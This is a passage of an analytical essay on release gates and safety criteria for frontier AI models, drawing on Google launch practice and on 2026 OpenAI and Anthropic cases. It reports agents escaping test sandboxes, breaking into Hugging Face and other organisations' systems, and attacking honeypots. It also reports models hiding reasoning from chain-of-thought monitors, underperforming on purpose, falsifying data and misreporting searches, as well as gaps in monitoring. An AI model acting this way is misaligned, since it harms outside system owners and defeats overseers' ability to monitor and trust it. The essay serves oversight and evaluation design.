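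This argument is reasonable if the danger comes from what a model can do, because a less capable model adds little danger beyond that of one already on sale. It is weaker if the danger comes from how a model tends to behave, since a less capable model can also behave worse. Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, reported that after both models were trained on insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave malicious answers to unrelated questions substantially more often than the older GPT-4o. OpenAI's decision was about what to publish, so it doesn't show that the company skipped its internal tests. But outsiders had much less information to check whether the label was right.

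Who applies the label therefore matters almost as much as how it is defined. At Google, LCEs worked out which kinds of launch were low risk, so the developers who wanted a shorter checklist did not write the rule. An AI company could also have its reviewers write the rule, and have them fully examine a random sample of the changes that developers call minor. If they found serious problems, the company would need to change the definition. An AI company's definition would probably need more conditions than Google's two, including whether a change gives the model new tools, weakens a safeguard or lets a new group of people use it.

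### Harm before launch

A launch review is enough only if a product can do little harm before users have it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, during an internal test of hacking skill in July 2026, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's systems. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release, so no launch review would have prevented the break-ins.

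Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models accessed real organisations' systems during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

OpenAI ran the July tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to measure what the models could do. This is sensible, but it means a model may be most dangerous before any customer can use it. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack the surrounding systems in this kind of test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software.

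OpenAI had also left these tests out of its chain-of-thought monitoring, in which automated systems check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying what the models had done.

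In late May, one team at OpenAI saw agents (models that work through tasks on their own) communicating in unapproved ways and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. Their staff closed the weaknesses they had found and the tests resumed, but by 8 July the agents had found another way out. A decision to restart can therefore need as much scrutiny as a decision to launch. OpenAI now says it is writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve its restart.

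### The training pauses of 2026

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the slowdown might be the first public example of a leading developer delaying a model specifically because of its hacking ability. On 2 September, Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused some of its advanced training.

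OpenAI set several conditions for the work to resume. It had to better isolate the programs that run model-written code, so that a single breach would not give the model internet access. It also had to monitor all reinforcement learning and evaluations that gave tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an existing OpenAI model. For Astra, which OpenAI suspected of having critical hacking ability, it had to monitor every use with tools. Before restarting its largest training run on 28 August, OpenAI ran smaller training experiments to see how its models behaved.

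Some workloads stayed paused for longer while engineers moved them to safer systems. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. eWeek compares this to giving up a fifth of an advanced computing cluster, which is probably an overstatement because OpenAI's estimate leaves out the computing power used for training.

OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models again about four weeks after restarting its largest run. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the halt came hours after OpenAI disclosed a review of several incidents from the summer in which agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (Reuters, 2026) instead attributes the halt to a configuration error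 that gave a research model limited internet access in September. The incidents and the error may both have contributed.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after tightening security and barring internet access. To test the new defences, it set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. Such testing is better evidence that the defences work than a list of completed upgrades. But OpenAI had also attacked its own research environments before resuming work in August, and a model still got online the following month.

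Monitoring can also have gaps. Reuters reported that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring system during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

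### Five places for a gate

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that developers' policies typically call for evaluating models during training, before deployment and afterwards. An evaluation is a gate only if work can't continue until someone accepts the result. The table lists five points at which a developer could require that acceptance.

| Gate | What it can catch | What it tends to miss | Main cost |
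|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a large training run | Poor isolation, missing monitoring, confusion over who can stop the run | Abilities and habits the model has yet to acquire | Idle computers and delayed research |
| Internal deployment | Unwanted actions on real work, excessive access to company systems | Misuse by the public | Staff wait for a useful tool |
| Limited access | Problems that appear with real customers | Rare harms, and misuse by people who would not get early access | Slower sales, and staff to watch early users |
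| General release | Safeguards too weak for hostile users | Harm during training and testing | A missed launch date |
| Material update | Risks from new prompts, new tools or further training | Changes that someone wrongly calls minor | Repeated tests and slower repairs |

At the first gate, the model isn't finished, so reviewers mostly have to judge how well the developer will contain and monitor it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reviewing runs already under way is important because a model that was harmless at the start may be harmful a month later.

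*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI would review training runs. Someone outside the group that wrote the safety case writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond to it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety, the chief scientist and a head or vice president of research, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them.

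On paper, this gives OpenAI's reviewers more power over training than its Safety Advisory Group has over releases, because leadership can reject the group's advice. The people with the veto are still senior leaders, some of whom are responsible for research progress, but any one of them can stop the run.

Internal deployment needs a separate gate because ordinary work can reveal behaviour that tests do not. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks that, during limited use inside the company, failed in new ways that the existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, trained the model further and began monitoring whole sequences of its actions. It then restored access for a limited group. A developer that had treated internal use as an informal trial, without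 watching for problems, might have learned much less.

Even this gate would have come too late for the models that attacked Hugging Face, because they were still being tested. A developer therefore also needs a rule for tests, at least when a capable model has tools and reduced safeguards. Formal policies only partly cover this early period. OpenAI applies the risk process in its Frontier Governance Framework to models it has released externally. It applies the process to internal models only in some cases, for risks from a model circumventing oversight.

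Limited access lets a developer learn from outsiders while it can still identify and contact them all. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced hacking abilities first, and to expand access for defensive work later. Such testers are likely to find faults that interfere with legitimate work. They are less useful for predicting what criminals will attempt, unless the developer asks some of them to attempt misuse.

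A review at general release can still stop a model that has passed every earlier gate. OpenAI pulled GPT-6.1 Astra in September, and Saachi Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". AP's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence at completing tasks against unauthorised behaviour, and that its own researchers had voiced concerns. OpenAI made the announcement the day before its annual developer conference. By this stage a company has already paid for the training and may have told customers when to expect the model, so refusing release is far more expensive than it would have been earlier.

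The last gate, for material updates, depends most on how the developer classifies its changes. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has to revise a model's safety report if further training changes the model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. It also has to consider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. This regular check is useful because a developer might make twenty changes in half a year, each too small to require a review, and end up with a product very different from the one its reviewers approved.

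## Writing the criteria a model must meet

A reviewer who can stop a release needs to know what would justify stopping it. Google's launch checklist provides much of this guidance. Google expects every question on the checklist to have a good reason behind it, and every instruction to be concrete and practical for developers to follow.

Google also removes old questions. Once or twice a year, a member of the launch team reviews the whole checklist for obsolete items, then updates parts of it with help from specialists. When Google builds a shared tool for a common problem, it can replace a long section with a one-line instruction to use the tool.

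An AI company could adopt most of this quite easily. The exception is Google's preference for questions justified by a past launch disaster, since reviewers of AI models also have to guard against harms that have not happened before.

### What can replace a past disaster

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework almost reverses Google's preference. One of its five conditions for the risks that the company tracks most closely is that the harm must be "net new". This means that nobody could cause it at the same scale or cost without frontier AI, using the tools available in about 2021. Nearly by definition, a risk that meets this condition has no track record.

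OpenAI uses threat models instead. A threat model describes who might cause harm, the steps they would have to take and which of those steps an AI model could make easier. For biological weapons, OpenAI's staff suppose that one of the main obstacles for a novice is practical laboratory skill, so they test whether a model can find the mistake in a failed experiment. The threat model is the reason for including the test, just as a past launch disaster is the reason for including an item on Google's list. But engineers can't check a threat model against logs as they can an account of an outage, so people can only argue about whether it is right. If a novice's main obstacle were actually buying the materials, the laboratory tests would be measuring the wrong thing.

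Google faced a mild version of this problem with Android. It had rarely dealt with software that ran on millions of phones and couldn't be fixed quickly, so its launch coordination engineers asked mobile specialists which of the old questions applied and which new ones they needed. Google advises engineers in this position to remember each question's purpose, so that they don't apply it mindlessly to a product it doesn't suit. OpenAI also consults specialists. It held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders to prepare for models that could help experts design new pathogens. But OpenAI is trying to prevent the first disaster, while Google could correct its checklist after a bad mobile launch.

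Near misses are probably the best substitute for disasters as a source of criteria, because they at least prove that a failure is possible. OpenAI wrote one of its most informative tests of GPT-6 Astra after its models broke into Hugging Face. But a company that learns only from near misses will be well prepared for a repeat of the last one and less prepared for new kinds of failure.

OpenAI narrows the list further by requiring that a harm be measurable and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Slow harms that are repairable in principle therefore fall outside the strictest rules, and OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework in 2025. The company still tests for some harms of this kind, including users' emotional reliance on a chatbot, but a bad result doesn't trigger the framework's requirement to halt development.

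### Capability thresholds

Capability thresholds turn threat models into conditional rules. OpenAI sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", in each area it tracks. A model that reaches "High" significantly increases an existing danger and needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" creates a new kind of danger and also needs safeguards during development.

In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can, without human help, find flaws that software makers don't know about and turn them into working attacks of every severity on "many hardened real-world critical systems". Hardened systems have extra protection against attack. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

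OpenAI has published two definitions of the harm it is trying to prevent. The Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet legal requirements, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident. An attack on a hospital network that killed 200 people would meet the legal definition but fall well short of the Preparedness Framework's. When OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework in May, it described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation for managing the most serious risks. A reviewer therefore needs to know which definition applies to each criterion. OpenAI says it considers the probability of harm as well as its scale,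 but it sets no limit on that probability in either document.

Nobody can test directly for words such as "many" and "hardened", so OpenAI's staff choose substitute tests and set an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests the model may have reached the level. One test has 322 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI set the threshold at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra scored 55.8%. A threshold like this is easy to defend because it compares the model with people who do the work.

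OpenAI had more trouble with its biological tests for the Critical level. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI found it difficult to choose thresholds for three new tests, and set provisional ones after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It also retired an older test partly because of a leak, a flaw that can make even a precise threshold unreliable. The test asked models to pick out working proteins from groups of five without saying how many worked, but a label in the test software contained the words "single_true", and some unfinished versions of the model inferred the number from it.

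A threshold is attractive mainly because a company commits to it before knowing the result. But the company commits only to having adequate safeguards, and someone still has to decide what is adequate. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It requires staff to choose a measure of success and a pass mark for each safeguard, but doesn't set the marks itself. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objected that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, which leaves little for anyone to hold the company to.

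### Anthropic's move towards arguments

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, also used thresholds. Each level of capability required a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, and the policy implied that the company would pause if it couldn't put them in place. Anthropic defined the early levels in detail and left the later ones mostly undefined.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this system with version 3.0, explaining that the thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were still ambiguous, and by the time such trials finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic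 added the safeguards anyway as a precaution, but found that its uncertainty made it hard to persuade governments and other companies to act.

Anthropic also found that it might be unable to meet its later requirements alone. It cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, describes its highest security standard for protecting a model's weights as "currently not possible". By Google's standards, an instruction that no developer can follow is badly written. Applying that reasoning to a dangerous model is risky, because if nobody can build the protection the model needs, the right response may be to hold it back. Anthropic says it considered defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat their purpose.

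Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports that bring together a model's abilities, the ways it could cause harm and the protections in place, and then assess the overall risk. The policy also recommends that all developers of sufficiently capable models provide a "strong argument" that catastrophe won't become significantly more likely. An argument can cover risks that a threshold misses, such as two moderate abilities that are dangerous together. Developers also have to resolve any ambiguous step before the argument succeeds, whereas an ambiguous test score may not count as crossing a threshold.

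This advantage depends on a rule that the release waits until the argument succeeds, and Anthropic has not committed to such a rule. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that the "strong argument" is a recommendation to the industry. Version 3.0 also drops Anthropic's earlier promise that, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, Anthropic would make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels.

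Williams and Freund's main concern was the loss of the implied commitment to pause. They think this makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because reporting a high risk and defending the release anyway will attract less attention than breaking a promise. They add that Anthropic has lost some trust by letting people believe the commitment was more binding than it was. Version 3.0 also specifies protections for only the next level of capability, while the old policy covered the next two. It removed references to cyber operations without explanation, less than six months before hacking ability became OpenAI's most urgent problem.

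Still, Williams and Freund ended up more favourable than they began. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They doubted that Anthropic would have paused, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also valued the Risk Reports for covering some models used only inside the company and for explaining its decisions to proceed. But Anthropic mostly sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

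In practice a developer needs both a threshold and an argument. A threshold is good for deciding when to examine a danger seriously, because staff can agree on it beforehand and apply it quickly. Deciding whether the safeguards are then good enough requires an argument. OpenAI already works roughly this way. When a model crosses a threshold, staff must write a report that lists the routes to severe harm, the safeguard against each and the risk that remains. Neither company has published a clear statement of how convincing the argument must be.

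### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's assessment of Astra is the most detailed public example of such criteria in use. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in the model. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached that level, and released the model two days later.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test in which a model turns known flaws in a browser component into attacks. OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. On that test, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

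OpenAI's security experts then had Astra try to attack a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of its normal protections. It took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Astra also started from an ordinary user's account on the operating system and gained full control in under 12 hours.

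Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, reported less alarming results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges that involved finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But it never succeeded against a fully hardened target and solved none of the seven most difficult challenges. One browser and one operating system are arguably not "many" systems, and OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened". The wording would have allowed OpenAI to label Astra only High. OpenAI chose the stricter label, which was sensible given what the model had done to the browser, but a company in more of a hurry could have chosen the lower one.

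The label triggered two sets of safeguards, one against malicious users and one against the model acting without authorisation. OpenAI addressed malicious use by training Astra to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It also kept automated classifiers that can block harmful answers, made the model more cautious with accounts it considered risky, and reserved the more advanced security work for approved users. It addressed unauthorised actions by extending its internal monitoring to customers' use of the model with tools. Inside the company, it encrypted Astra's saved versions and required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it.

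The table compares Astra with Sol. The first four results improved and the last two got worse.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses hacking requests disguised by a jailbreak | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| Attacks an off-limits target planted in an extremely hard task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tries to get around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Serious misbehaviour flagged in 54,218 simulated work tasks | 73 | 34 |
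| Obeys an instruction to alter its written reasoning | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Length of mathematics problem it can usually solve without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The rise in refusals is real, but it somewhat overstates Astra's improvement. OpenAI's attack software wrote the prompts to defeat earlier models, so Sol was bound to do badly. To check that Astra had not just learned to recognise familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had never used in training. It also ran the test without the classifiers that protect the public product. In this test, 8.5% of the attacks got through, and a determined user can try many times. OpenAI's system card gives no score that Astra had to reach, so readers can see that the model improved but can't tell whether it passed.

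The second row comes from the test OpenAI wrote after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI gave the models nearly impossible hacking tasks and placed an easier target, a honeypot, in the surrounding system, where a model working honestly would not look. Sol attacked the honeypot in more than half of its attempts (56%, according to an earlier OpenAI announcement). Astra never attacked it, and solved the assigned task properly 1.3% of the time. OpenAI had not trained Astra on this test or on imitations of it, although it had penalised cheating in other tasks. The company warns that a clean result on two planted targets is limited evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

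The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a reason to take that warning seriously when it put Astra in a simulated hacking exercise. Internet access appeared to have been left on by accident, and earlier attempts at the exercise had failed. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra went outside the exercise, for example by planting malicious code in other people's simulated software projects or inventing identities to win their developers' trust. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often seemed to suspect it was in a simulation, and the institute could not tell how much that affected the model's behavior.

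The honeypot test and the institute's exercise measure nearly the same fault, attacking something outside the task when the task is too hard. Astra did this in none of OpenAI's runs and in about one in eight of the institute's. A criterion that names a particular test can therefore give the wrong result. It would be safer for the criterion to name the behaviour and for someone other than the developer to write a new test for it.

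The last two rows of the table are about how easily people can supervise the model. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, and Astra is much better than Sol at controlling what it writes there and at working without writing anything. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught less than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all of Sol's. Monitors that could also see the model's actions did far better on conspicuous misbehaviour and caught every attack on the honeypot, but they did poorly at noticing that a model was failing on purpose.

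OpenAI released Astra anyway, after its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and leadership judged the safeguards sufficient. Its stated reason was that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect safety and security restrictions. But Sol had attacked the honeypot more often than not, and improvement on a poor predecessor doesn't establish that a model is safe enough. The comparison also sets one kind of evidence against another with no agreed way to weigh them. Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of safety when a model is better at hiding misbehaviour.

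For future models, OpenAI says it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. OpenAI does not say what the limit is.

### Whether an error budget can cover model harms

Software engineers avoid such vagueness by setting an error budget, which would also suit some of a model's failures quite well. The fourth row of the table comes from a test in which OpenAI reran its employees' past coding tasks with each model, and a monitor graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Grade 3 means something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

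If a company required 99.9% of these tasks to be free of misbehaviour at grade 3 or above, the budget for 54,218 tasks would be 54 failures. Sol, with 73, would have exceeded it, and Astra, with 34, would have used about 63%. After release, the company could keep counting failures in real use and stop giving the model new tools or permissions whenever the budget ran out. Like Google's developers, its researchers would have agreed to the number before they knew whose work it would disrupt.

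The count is less trustworthy than a count of failed web requests, because a server has no influence over the system that records its errors. The monitor flags misbehaviour based on the model's reasoning, so a model that reveals less in its reasoning could receive fewer flags without behaving better, and Astra does reveal less. Before relying on such a budget, a company would need to check a sample of unflagged tasks by another method.

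It would also have to separate failures by severity. Grade 4 is for misbehaviour that is part of a broader plan by the model, and neither model received that grade in the replay. A single confirmed grade 4 case ought to stop a release, however much of the budget remained.

The method fails altogether for the rarest harms. Suppose a company would tolerate a 1% chance each year of contributing to a disaster that killed more than 50 people. It would expect to count zero disasters in almost every year, but even if the true chance were 5%, it would still count zero in 19 years out of 20. The budget would look untouched until one event exceeded it by a factor of a hundred. Google can disregard an enormous outage and start again because its service comes back, but nobody can do that after a disaster that kills people.

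A company can still set error budgets for the safeguards meant to prevent a disaster, since classifiers and monitors are software services that fail often enough for their failures to be counted. It could require its monitors to check 99.9% of the model's tool calls, or to raise 99% of alerts within 30 minutes, as OpenAI aims to do inside the company. If the monitors fell short, the company would restrict the model until they recovered, without waiting for anyone to be hurt. Such a budget would expose easily overlooked weak spots. For example, OpenAI's monitoring of customers cannot automatically pause conversations that reach the model as separate, unconnected requests.

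Mistaken refusals can also be counted. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that Astra's safeguards allowed 95.3% of harmless biology requests, down from 99% for Sol. A limit on mistaken refusals would discourage a company from meeting its safety targets by refusing more requests of every kind. Meeting these budgets would show that the safeguards are running and not obstructing too many honest users, but not that they work against a skilled attacker.

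### One criterion, written twice

OpenAI's unspecified limit on monitoring is a good subject for an exercise. A careless reviewer might turn it into this:

> The model must remain sufficiently monitorable, and any decline must stay within acceptable limits.

No model could clearly fail this. It names no test and no number, and if two people disagreed about a result, the one with more authority would win. A more useful version might read:

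> After training ends, testers from outside the training team choose 40 sabotage tasks. They instruct the model to complete each task and hide what it is doing. They run every task 25 times at each reasoning setting that users can select. At each setting, the monitoring system must page the security team in at least 95% of the runs in which the sabotage succeeds. If the system falls short at any setting, or if the testers have not finished, nobody may use the model with tools outside the test environment. The head of monitoring owns this item and reviews the tasks every six months and after any incident that the monitors miss. The item is included because, in tests in 2026, GPT-6 Astra sometimes completed sabotage tasks without triggering OpenAI's most urgent alert.

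The testers tell the model to misbehave because a model that rarely does so without being told to would give them too few cases to count. They choose the tasks late so that nobody can train the model to pass them. Stating the reason for an item lets a later reviewer remove the item once that reason no longer applies. The rule about unfinished tests prevents a deadline from deciding whether the model is released.

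The 95% figure is only an illustration. A company would have to justify its own figure by explaining what happens in the runs the monitor misses. If a second safeguard would stop most of those runs, 95% might be higher than necessary. But if the model could do irreparable damage with a single action before anyone responded to the alert, even 99% would be too low, and the company would need to prevent the model from taking that action.

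## Gathering evidence of harms that cause no outage

Outages are unusually easy to detect and investigate. Users notice them within minutes, and engineers can count the failed requests and usually trace them to a recent change. An outage also hurts the company that caused it, not only its customers.

If failures take months to appear, a company using an error budget may approve several more releases before it learns that an earlier one was bad. It also can't tell when the budget has run out without counting failures, or choose which release to hold back without knowing which change did the damage. And a company that feels none of the harm has much less reason to stop releasing.

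### Four kinds of harm

Misuse by a few users is hard to detect because someone who gets a model's help with a crime has no reason to report it. The company can count the attempts its classifiers catch, but the ones they miss are the dangerous ones. The crime may happen months later, somewhere else, and the criminal may have used several companies' models. OpenAI accepts in its Frontier Governance Framework that it may learn of a safety incident from regulators or the press, as well as from its own monitoring, employees and users.

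When a chatbot harms a user's judgement or health, there may be a record of the conversation but not of what the user did afterwards. Someone who develops a delusion while talking to a chatbot may also have been ill, lonely or short of sleep, so it is difficult to say how much the chatbot contributed. The user may even rate the conversation highly. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on flattering chatbots followed a *New York Times* article about people sent "spiraling" by their conversations with chatbots. The article described individual people, and a few cases are not enough to estimate how common the harm is.

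Unauthorised actions by agents leave much better records, but somebody has to read them. OpenAI dates the first unapproved message between the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in to 12 May 2026, and their first unapproved internet access to 26 May. It opened a security incident only on 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal server and caused an outage. The misconduct had gone on for almost eight weeks by then, and the formal response began only after it caused a kind of failure that engineers are used to.

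The later and more serious harm was largely to another company, Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own models on 20 July. OpenAI was also harmed, because the agents had read 956 secrets stored in its systems. But its products stayed available throughout, so an error budget for ChatGPT would have been unaffected.

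Anthropic took even longer to find similar incidents. OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, beginning in April. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by then, and neither had noticed. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Once the company looked, it could count the incidents and identify the model responsible for each, which is rarely possible with the other harms discussed here.

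Launch reviews are least suited to slow social effects, such as gradual changes in what people believe or how well they can write without help. These effects build up over years, many companies and other causes contribute to them, and they also affect people who have never used a chatbot. Because nobody can attribute them to a particular launch, a reviewer can do very little about them. OpenAI's framework says that monitoring after release may be a better way to deal with harmful manipulation, including influence operations, than testing a model beforehand, and it describes OpenAI's approach to this risk as exploratory.

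| Harm | When someone notices | Whether anyone can count it | Whether anyone can trace it to a change | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | Within minutes | Yes, from server logs | Usually | Users and the company |
| Misuse by a few users | Often after months, or never | Only the attempts the company catches | Rarely | Mostly people outside the company |
| Harm to a user's judgement or health | After days or years | Poorly | Sometimes, if an update was abrupt | The user and people close to them |
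| Unauthorised agent actions | After days or months | Yes, if someone searches the records | Often to a particular model | Whoever owns the system, sometimes the company |
| Slow social effects | After years | Hardly at all | No | Almost everyone |

### What a clean test run proves

A company can't wait for such harms to show up, so its reviewers depend heavily on tests. They most hope to find no failures, but it is easy to read too much into that result.

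Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of tasks, and testers give it *n* tasks that are independent of each other. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, statisticians set that chance at 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

This is the "rule of three". After *n* tasks without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

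OpenAI's replay of 54,218 coding tasks produced no misbehaviour of the most severe grade from Astra, so the upper bound on the rate of such failures is about one in 18,000 tasks. If users gave the model an illustrative 100 million similar tasks a day, a failure rate at that bound would mean about 5,500 such failures every day. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but the replay alone can't establish that. To bring the upper bound down to one failure a day, testers would need to run 300 million tasks without such a failure, which is as many as users would submit in three days.

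The bound also assumes that the tasks are independent and that testers notice every failure. If the 54,000 tasks were minor variations on 500 situations, they might provide little more evidence than 500 independent tasks, and the upper bound would rise to about 600,000 failures a day. If the monitor caught only half of the failures, the original bound would double to about 11,000.

Tests also need more runs as models improve and failures become rarer. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task, and OpenAI reports that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of only 100 runs. A company that reused the 100-run test on Astra would have had about an 84% chance of finding no falsified data.

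### How test tasks differ from real use

Even a large number of test tasks is not enough if they are the wrong tasks. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains that testers have to think of a harm before they can write a test for it, and that they often choose prompts that caused trouble in the past. Such prompts are useful for finding out how a model behaves under pressure, but poor for estimating how often it will misbehave with ordinary users.

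To get closer to real use, OpenAI now replays recent conversations. It has the new model replace the old model's last answer, then searches the new answers for misbehaviour. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations this way in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 and fixed the forecasts before looking at the real figures.

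Replays predicted large changes much better than difficult prompts did. When a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases, compared with 7 for difficult prompts. The typical replay forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5.

But Williams and colleagues badly underestimated one kind of misbehaviour, in which the model used a web browser as a calculator and told the user it had done a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. On their main statistical measure, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were also no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same. Replays are therefore most valuable when a new model behaves quite differently from the old one, which is also when reviewers most need them.

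The method cannot reliably measure behaviour that occurs less often than once in 200,000 messages. At 100 million messages a day, such behaviour could still occur up to 500 times daily. A sample of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million. OpenAI therefore still relies on people who deliberately attack its models to look for the rarest and worst failures.

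Old conversations are also an imperfect guide to new ones, because people try new things with a more capable model. The ChatGPT study left out business customers, developers who connect to the models directly, and conversations with attached files. The Astra replay used only the work of OpenAI employees, and OpenAI treats it mainly as evidence about use inside the company. Its engineers presumably describe coding tasks more precisely than beginners do, and few of them attempt fraud.

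### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Over 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with an updated one. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. It also reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the explanation OpenAI published on 29 April.

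In that explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term user feedback. Its longer report of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described a more complicated cause. The update combined several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model for the kinds of answers users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also sometimes made the problem worse.

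OpenAI had reviewed the update before releasing it. The results of its offline tests, which measure a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, including on behaviour. None of the tests used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but the launch process didn't yet include that work. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and the company used its tests for deception and invented facts more to track progress than to stop a release.

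Next, OpenAI compared the new model with the old one in A/B tests. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

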